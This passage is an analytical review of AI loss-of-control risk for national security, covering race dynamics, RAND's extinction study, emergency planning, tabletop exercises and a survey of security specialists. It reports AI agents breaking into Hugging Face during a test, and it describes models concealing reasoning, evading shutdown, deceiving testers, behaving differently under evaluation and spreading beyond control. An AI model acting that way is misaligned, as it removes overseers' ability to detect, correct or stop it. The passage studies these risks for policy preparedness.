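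The article calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does. RAND has also used game theory to model the race, treating the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of getting AGI first and the perceived risks of developing it. RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduced the subject with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The difference between the two dilemmas is easiest to see with invented scores, where a higher number is better for the state.

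| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races, so a promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement. In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Such dangers would lower the scores for racing in the table, and could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

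AI Frontiers concludes that states can tolerate imperfect inspections if racing is dangerous enough. The scores support this up to a point. If the score for a race by both countries fell from 2 to 1.5, a state would need only 33 per cent confidence that its rival would also hold back. But if holding back alone meant permanent domination, and its score fell from 1 to −2 with the other scores as in the table, the state would need 80 per cent confidence. People who fear China's victory more than a shared catastrophe will therefore demand much stricter inspections than people who fear the catastrophe more, even if both groups agree on how likely China is to cheat.

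The article is optimistic about those inspections because a superintelligence project would need enormous computing power, and intelligence agencies could monitor electricity use and the movements of leading researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, but doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations. The two camps differ mostly over whether threats of sabotage should come first. Both would have to deal with companies that use the same data centres to run commercial chatbots and to research their successors. An inspector could count the chips there fairly easily, but would also have to find out what they were computing.

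## Could a superintelligence itself become the adversary?

Most security writing on superintelligence assumes that one government would use it against another. In the loss-of-control scenario, the system acts against people in general, including those who built it, and defence analysts have few methods designed for such an opponent. Even an inspector who knew what every chip in a data centre was computing might not know whether the resulting system would obey its owners.

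Analysts usually judge a threat by what a known actor wants and what it can do. The political scientist J. David Singer put this into a formula in 1958:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies the two estimates, a very low value for either makes the threat small. France could destroy London with nuclear weapons, but it has no wish to, so British planners do not treat France as a threat. Analysts can make such judgements because they can count missiles, intercept orders and study a government's past behaviour.

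None of this works for a superintelligence. It does not exist yet, so nobody can measure its capabilities, and any advance list of them would probably be incomplete, because a superintelligence could presumably think of methods that people could not. Its intent would be even harder to judge. Developers shape a model's goals through training but cannot reliably check what it has learned, and a model hiding a dangerous goal might answer questions exactly as a harmless one would. A superintelligence could also do great damage without wanting to hurt anyone, for example if it disabled its off switch so that it could finish a task.

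Deterring a superintelligence would be difficult because a government has to know what an opponent values before it can threaten to take it away. The system would also start out inside its owner's computers, with passwords and permissions that people had given it, so it would be more like a disloyal employee than a foreign army.

### Judging the danger without knowing the motive

Some analysts define loss of control without reference to the AI's intent. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, proposes that defence programmes judge control to have failed if the people responsible can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain an AI's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. For example, an operator might order a logistics system to stop redirecting shipments and see a confirmation on the screen while another part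 of the system kept issuing changes. The operator would have lost control of that operation whether the cause was rebellion or a software fault.

The first report from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, published in September 2026, also left intent out of its definition of loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, citing the July attack on Hugging Face as his example. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before that attack, stated that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The two claims are compatible because Russell meant that one company temporarily lost control of some of its computers, while the safety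 report is about humanity as a whole.

Intelligence agencies have long used "indications and warning", a method of listing the signs that would precede an attack and then watching for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts this method to AI. Its signs include a model concealing its reasoning, getting round a shutdown mechanism, or changing its behaviour during evaluation. The paper sets out five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. At Level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2, there have been isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same sign.

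The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking a test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into a real company, which suggests Level 2 or above. Analysts would also have to consider that a capable AI might suppress the warning signs on the list, whereas an army massing at a border is hard to hide.

Disaster planners avoid the problem of intent more easily, because floods and earthquakes have none. In a study for the Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. China similarly classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The comparison helps officials decide who would restore power or run hospitals after an AI disaster. It is less useful for estimating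 how likely one is, because there is no record of past superintelligences like the geological record of eruptions. Unlike a volcano, a superintelligence might also change its behaviour in response to emergency plans.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, is the most systematic study of the worst case. It examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the team doubted AI could cause human extinction and set out to disprove their own view. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

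One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, so the team looked for one. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They examined three routes to extinction.

| Route | Main obstacle | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to kill everyone, directly or through their after-effects | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
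| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves and survive | The team could not rule it out, or say whether it was likely |
| Geoengineering | Someone would have to make huge quantities of gas without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The nuclear finding is the firmest. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), AI might contribute to a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived leaders with false messages or sensor data, or if it gained unauthorised control of the weapons. But Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. This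 finding covers only extinction, and a defence ministry would fail as completely in a war that killed most of its population as in one that killed everyone.

Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk, though Vermeer calls it a plausible one.

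Geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate, is the route that came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis, but it has the weakest connection to AI. The team found that speeding up ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. However, industry can make other gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute, since the danger comes from the gases and a hostile government could in principle make them without AI.

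In all three cases, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. There is some evidence that AI could acquire the third, because researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests. The fourth, surviving without human maintenance, looks much further away. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", but a robot that can carry boxes around a warehouse cannot necessarily repair a power station. The first, intent, is the hardest to assess, for the same reasons that threat analysts find it hard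 to assess in general. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

Considering each route separately probably understates the danger somewhat. As the team noted, an attacker might combine methods, and each would then not need to be as effective. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### What does "cannot rule it out" mean?

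A team that says it "cannot rule out" an event is reporting the limits of its knowledge, which is different from finding the event likely. There are many events that nobody can rule out and nobody prepares for. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, uses almost the same words about human extinction from any cause.

The choice of hypothesis also affects how the result sounds. Vermeer's team started from the claim that AI could not be shown to threaten extinction. That claim mostly held up, so the study reads as mildly reassuring. If they had started from the claim that AI could cause extinction and looked for a reason to reject it on each route, the same evidence would have given them one for nuclear war but not for the other two, and the study would have sounded alarming.

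Readers also cannot convert the findings into a probability, because they may disagree about how much of the danger the study examined. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent before reading the study, and both then accept its finding that rules out nuclear war. The first had divided the risk equally among the three routes, so her estimate falls to about 2 per cent. The second had given each route only 0.2 percentage points and attributed the remaining 2.4 to methods that nobody has thought of, so his estimate falls only to about 2.8 per cent.

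The second analyst's view is close to that of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group. The group argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to confine itself to the three routes, and that Vermeer's team were in effect trying to predict the thoughts of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a good reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, because the hypothesis covered any tool an AI might have and the team tested only three. But it isn't positive evidence of danger. One reader of the post asked for a concrete example of another method, and without one, nobody can test the claim.

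The observatory also argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million, and was followed by the country's surrender. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. This is a real gap in the study, because loss of control is the event that most people in the field fear, and Vermeer's team did not try to estimate how hard it would be for an AI to achieve. The historical comparison is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy their cities. An AI would need robots, or people willing to work for it, and the observatory suggests that it could steal money to hire people.

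Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would reduce the danger from people as well as from AI. He also supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Opposing a shutdown is a value judgement that the study's findings do not settle. Someone who gave more weight to future generations could accept all the findings and still want a pause.

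### Preparing for an emergency

Governments have to plan for events well short of extinction. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined whether the US government could detect and respond to loss of control and two other AI threats, using methods from counter-terrorism, cyber security and pandemic planning. Lawmakers have also begun to use the term "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among recent texts that address it.

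*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), the RAND study that called for an agreed definition of loss of control, found weaknesses at every stage of a response.

Detection depends mainly on tests that AI companies run before releasing a model and on their monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor every copy. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, so an engineer who notices an agent behaving oddly may have no rule for deciding whether to restart it or alert the government.

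Firewalls and programs that detect malicious software are essential, but Somani and colleagues doubt that they would be enough to contain an AI, especially if it had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They want developers to prepare and rehearse fast ways of containing a system. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers, track large stocks of computing power and help companies guard their models against theft.

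OpenAI's delay in discovering what its agents had done to Hugging Face supports these concerns about detection, but it doesn't show that the recommended measures would work against a superintelligence. Rehearsals would prepare staff for an AI that makes mistakes and leaves traces, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. A superintelligence might know about the plan and avoid triggering it.

Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that little research deals with what happens after containment fails. He divides the work into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that society can withstand the damage). Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered some extreme measures a government might take against an AI that had spread around the world. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate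 Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found that none was reliable and that each could itself cause catastrophic damage. A government would therefore be reluctant to use them unless it was nearly certain of the danger, and by then they might be even less likely to work.

These findings favour resilience, which does not require anyone to identify the attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a more ambitious RAND proposal to design safeguards that could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Such safeguards, if they were possible, would also stop a person who attacked with an obedient superintelligence. But engineers can test a safeguard only against the attackers available to them, so its strength against a superintelligence would remain unknown.

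### How much attention does it deserve?

Not everyone who wants governments to plan for loss of control thinks it is likely. Jim Mitre does not claim to know whether AGI will arrive, but he told RAND's interviewer that AGI would matter so much that it was prudent to think it through. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects.

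The premise is that officials can prepare usefully for an event without knowing its probability. Armed forces often do this, and the premise is reasonable for today's agents, since investigators can study real incidents and improve the plans. It is more doubtful for superintelligence, because a plan built on wrong guesses about the machine might give officials false confidence. RAND's researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. According to The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra thought in 2024 that AI was not an irreversible threat, and Kalra cited humanity's long record of resilience. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought it did threaten humanity's future, partly because a catastrophe could do so without killing everyone.

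Other analysts think talk of rogue superintelligence distracts from harm that is already happening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that because resources are limited, the more urgent dangers should come first. In a recent case that did not involve an AI escaping human control, a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

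This argument assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same money and staff. Suppose they do, and a government can spend $100 million either on preventing fraud and accidents worth $200 million, or on plans that would reduce the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by a tenth. If the chance is one in 1,000, the plans are the better choice only if the catastrophe would cost more than $2 trillion. If it is one in 100,000, the catastrophe would have to cost more than $200 trillion, which exceeds the world's annual economic output. The better choice depends on the probability of a catastrophe and how much the plans would reduce it, and nobody knows either.

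Vermeer observes that the practices that reduce the risk of extinction also reduce smaller and more certain harms. Jackson, whose case for resilience does not depend on superintelligence, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Incident reports, secure data centres and hospitals that can work offline all help protect against both extinction and lesser harms. Research on detecting hidden goals in a highly capable model competes more directly with work on lesser harms, because it would do little to stop a fraudster.

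Preparation could also carry political risks. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency rule seem normal before any emergency occurs. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Many state laws let a governor declare an emergency over almost any "man-made" disaster, then suspend regulations and seize private property. The institute therefore wants objective, verifiable conditions for declaring an AI emergency, and says a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. Somani and colleagues also want clear thresholds, but they worry more about officials acting too late. A single threshold may not satisfy both, because an AI could spread while officials waited for independent confirmation.

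American officials who dismiss the danger have mostly talked about competition. Trump brushed aside concerns about AI risk at the United Nations, Hegseth's January memo ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and Stanley compared a slowdown to disarmament. None of them explains why a very capable AI would stay under control. They seem to assume that an American lead makes the country safer, whatever else AI may do. That is plausible if the main danger is what China would do with an obedient superintelligence, but if nobody knows how to make one obedient, the first country to build one would also be the first to lose control of it.

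Leading AI companies are more worried about the near future. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have privately worked through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyber attack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, according to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, although OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The executives expected the public to turn on them and on Trump, and they wanted to influence the laws Congress would then consider. Their forecast concerns rogue agents and misuse by people, neither of which requires a superintelligence.

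## What have exercises and surveys of officials shown?

Government officials have also rehearsed the aftermath of an AI disaster. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". Usually, 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which cabinet-level officials such as the secretaries of state and defence agree on what to recommend to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting.

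Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis. They discuss what it means for national security, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or takes an unexpected direction, and at the end the players review their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Each player defends the interests of an office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. RAND sets each story 12 to 18 months in the future and tells the players to assume that the world is otherwise much as it is today.

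A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for the questions on which decisions depended, the capabilities the players wanted, and the plans they wished already existed. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND works this way because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, since the possible effects are too large and uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance.

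Soon after the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's reports on three of the scenarios, Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, together cover only 20 runs. Girven also named Cyber Surprise among the scenarios the team had yet to write up.

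### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyber attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that autonomous AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories, but they do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

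In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, as China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
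| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Immediate cooperation |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Suppose the players had put the odds at 50 per cent for China, 30 per cent for a rogue AI and 20 per cent for terrorists. Acting on the most likely explanation would still have given them an even chance of being wrong, and might have started a war with China. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

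Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, but had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could shut down only selected machines, since it would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications that officials needed to organise a response.

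Two groups could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Some of these concerns have looked more realistic since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible, so even the company that built the attacker had trouble identifying it. Unlike the players, however, OpenAI could then act to contain the agents. All four groups had also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. The US-China incident channel announced in September 2026 may serve that purpose, though there is no public sign that the exercises led to it.

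It matters who was in the room. The players were not all officials, as Smith and colleagues make clear.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

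In the first three runs, analysts from RAND and elsewhere outnumbered people with government experience 33 to six. Only the fourth run closely resembled a meeting of officials. Because Smith and colleagues pool the four discussions, readers cannot tell whether the officials preferred different options from the analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so even a breakdown by group would be hard to interpret.

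### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a race for AGI instead of the attack. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its own system has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

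The players had to judge whether a system was what its makers said it was and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They could not check either technical claim, and they wanted the government to be able to do so quickly. To speed up the American companies, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

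Players disagreed over how far the response should go. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI.

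This is probably the most useful result in the series, because it shows that disagreements about facts can lead to a disagreement about policy. Two principals with the same loyalties and the same intelligence report could recommend opposite things because one expected a lasting first-mover advantage and the other did not. Neither had any evidence from a real AGI. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which has no legal definition of AGI, could easily divide in the same way. However, the exercise is not evidence of what China is doing, because RAND wrote the $200 billion programme into the story. Public evidence does not show that Beijing has one.

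### Viral Uplift and the European exercises

The largest published set of exercise runs concerns biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

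The scenario did not require a superintelligence. The players disagreed about whether AI just makes existing biological threats worse or changes their nature. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, what would deter an attacker, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, a sensible choice because it would help whichever side was right about AI, and also against a natural pandemic.

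Across the three scenarios, players wanted to know who was behind the cyber attack, whether the company had really built AGI, and where the virus was spreading. They may have been right to want this information, but the format encouraged them to ask for it. RAND designed the exercises to find out which judgements players try to make and what capabilities they lack, and the analysts read the notes with those questions in mind. Players might have disagreed more and asked for less analysis if each had been required to commit ships or money.

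RAND has since used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The groups contained far more serving policymakers than most runs of Robot Insurgency, but the exercises were about cyber misuse, which is already happening.

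Companies would have to do much of the work in any of these emergencies, as the players in Robot Insurgency found when they tried to turn machines off. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, used five RAND exercises, interviews and published research to study how business and civil society could help. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the advanced research and technology moves faster than regulation.

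### Longer stories about the future

Other groups have looked at whole futures rather than single crises. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios of how AGI might change the world order. In one, "Cold War 2", decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China, according to RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). Another is called "The New '90s", presumably after the decade in which the United States had no equal.

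The premise of "Cold War 2" combines how centralised AGI development is with who gains power from it, and changing either variable produces a different future. For example, if a few American laboratories could build AGI and nobody could copy them, the same technology might strengthen the United States instead. Governments can at least watch for changes in the first variable. AISI's comparison of open Chinese models with closed ones helps them do this, because a shrinking gap means more people have access to nearly the best systems. The second variable is much harder to observe in advance because it depends on what AGI turns out to be good for.

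The Canadian report *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise in the spring of 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held it jointly with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and invited people from government, universities and business. The organisers call their findings preliminary and want more detailed planning to follow. They argue for immediate action partly because, they say, the most challenging scenarios are becoming more plausible. That may be correct, but establishing it would take evidence that a day of discussion can't provide, such as tests of AI models.

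*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which at least four governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, race to develop advanced AI. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years noticed several recurring patterns. Races destabilised the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cyber security was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

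Whether Washington and Beijing could agree to a joint pause is disputed, and the fragile agreements suggest that reaching such a deal may be easier than keeping it. But players can abandon a position without losing an election or a war, so a game may make agreement look easier than it is. *Intelligence Rising* is partly meant to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules put them in something like a race from the start, so it is unsurprising that they found racing dangerous.

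### Who plays the machine?

The designers of an exercise script its AI, which influences what the players conclude. RAND decided that the agents in Robot Insurgency would spread worldwide before anyone identified them and would not communicate. Many players then concluded that the government might be almost unable to respond, mainly because the agents had spread so widely. If the designers had confined the agents to two data centres, the same players would probably have been more confident. Repeating either version would not show which was more realistic.

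Repeating a scenario can still help find gaps in a government's preparations, even if the crisis in it never happens. If players from several departments all look for a plan and cannot find one, this is good evidence that the government lacks one. An auditor could check for such gaps without waiting for AGI, for example by establishing whether any American agency has a ranked list of infrastructure to disconnect, or the authority to order a company to turn off its robots. Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". He also calls the results a "growing empirical base", which is fair as long as readers remember that the evidence is about the players.

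It would be very difficult to script a superintelligence convincingly in a wargame. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for the Kennedy administration, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is manageable in an ordinary wargame because the enemy commander is also human, and an experienced officer can imagine roughly what he might try. An officer playing a machine much cleverer than any person is still limited to what a human officer could think of. The designers could instead give the machine whatever powers the story needs, but the players would then learn only that they lose to an opponent designed to be unbeatable.

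### What 111 security specialists believe

Unlike an exercise, which produces a group discussion, a survey records each person's views separately. The Institute for Security and Technology, which also devised the warning levels for loss of control, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that 87 per cent of respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include retired generals, diplomats, intelligence officials and congressional staff.

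The institute recruited people through its professional networks and let them suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire, designed to take about 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions on AI progress, warfare and policy, with optional sections for specialists in cyber security, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

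The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on superintelligence, supported the survey and was a project partner. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is also a donor to the RAND centre that ran Robot Insurgency, and RAND gives a similar assurance. People who already worry about catastrophic AI risk pay for much of this research, though neither connection shows that the results are wrong.

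| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Arrival of "AGI-like" systems | 63 per cent expect them by 2032, 80 per cent by 2035 |
| Arrival of "ASI-like" systems, meaning superintelligence | About five years after AGI |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 per cent, with the middle half of answers between 15 and 75 per cent |
| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four people put it at 10 per cent or more |
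| Whether operators could detect and correct an agent that exceeded its limits | 48 per cent said it depends entirely on implementation, 26 per cent that it is difficult or impossible |

Most of these people expect AGI within a decade and take loss of control seriously, but they seem to distinguish it from catastrophe. While 87 per cent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or higher, only about 25 per cent put the chance of a global catastrophe that high. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62 per cent gave loss of control a chance of 10 per cent or more and catastrophe a lower one, even though the question about catastrophe covered a longer period. They presumably expect that people would often regain control, or that an uncontrolled AI might do only limited damage.

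Different readings of the phrase "outside human control" may also help explain the wide range of answers on control, since some experts would already count a temporary lapse such as the attack on Hugging Face. The survey closed five days before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, so the answers do not reflect that discovery.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also compared each person's estimate of catastrophic risk with the level that person considered acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent gave an estimate at or above their own limit. The researchers write elsewhere that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit. This is a stronger claim, because the 61 per cent includes anyone whose estimate equals their limit, such as someone who expects a 5 per cent risk and would accept 5 per cent.

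Respondents were more concerned about how people would use AI than about AI itself. Asked for the top three AI threats to the country, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, 51 per cent automated disinformation, and 39 per cent humans gradually ceding decisions to AI. While 96 per cent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, only 56 per cent supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation.

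Respondents saw the main weaknesses in America's defences against AI threats as slow responses (59 per cent), legal and regulatory frameworks (48 per cent) and coordination between government and companies (38 per cent). This matches what players in RAND's exercises found. The two findings are not entirely independent, though, because the institute drew on the results of tabletop exercises when it wrote the survey questions.

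### How representative are they?

In a foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, write that they chose the sample size so that the audience would not be too biased in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct that kind of bias. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, surveying more of them only gives a more precise measure of a worried group. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues more carefully acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue, and they do not claim that it represents all national security officials.

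The sample justifies that caution. More than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 per cent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 35 per cent for defence and weapons. Military officers and analysts who have not worked on AI might answer very differently.

Even the views of the people the institute invited are uncertain, because only 111 of the 350 responded. If all 111 answered the question about AGI, about 70 of them expected it by 2032. The share among all 350 could then be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of the other 239 expected AGI by that date, to 88 per cent, if all of them did. The true figure is probably not close to either extreme, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

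Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the security specialists' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and the prediction site Metaculus. Other forecasters disagree. Two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI. The specialists' dates are therefore evidence of what people in their field believe, and perhaps of which forecasts they read, more than an additional reason to expect AGI by 2032.

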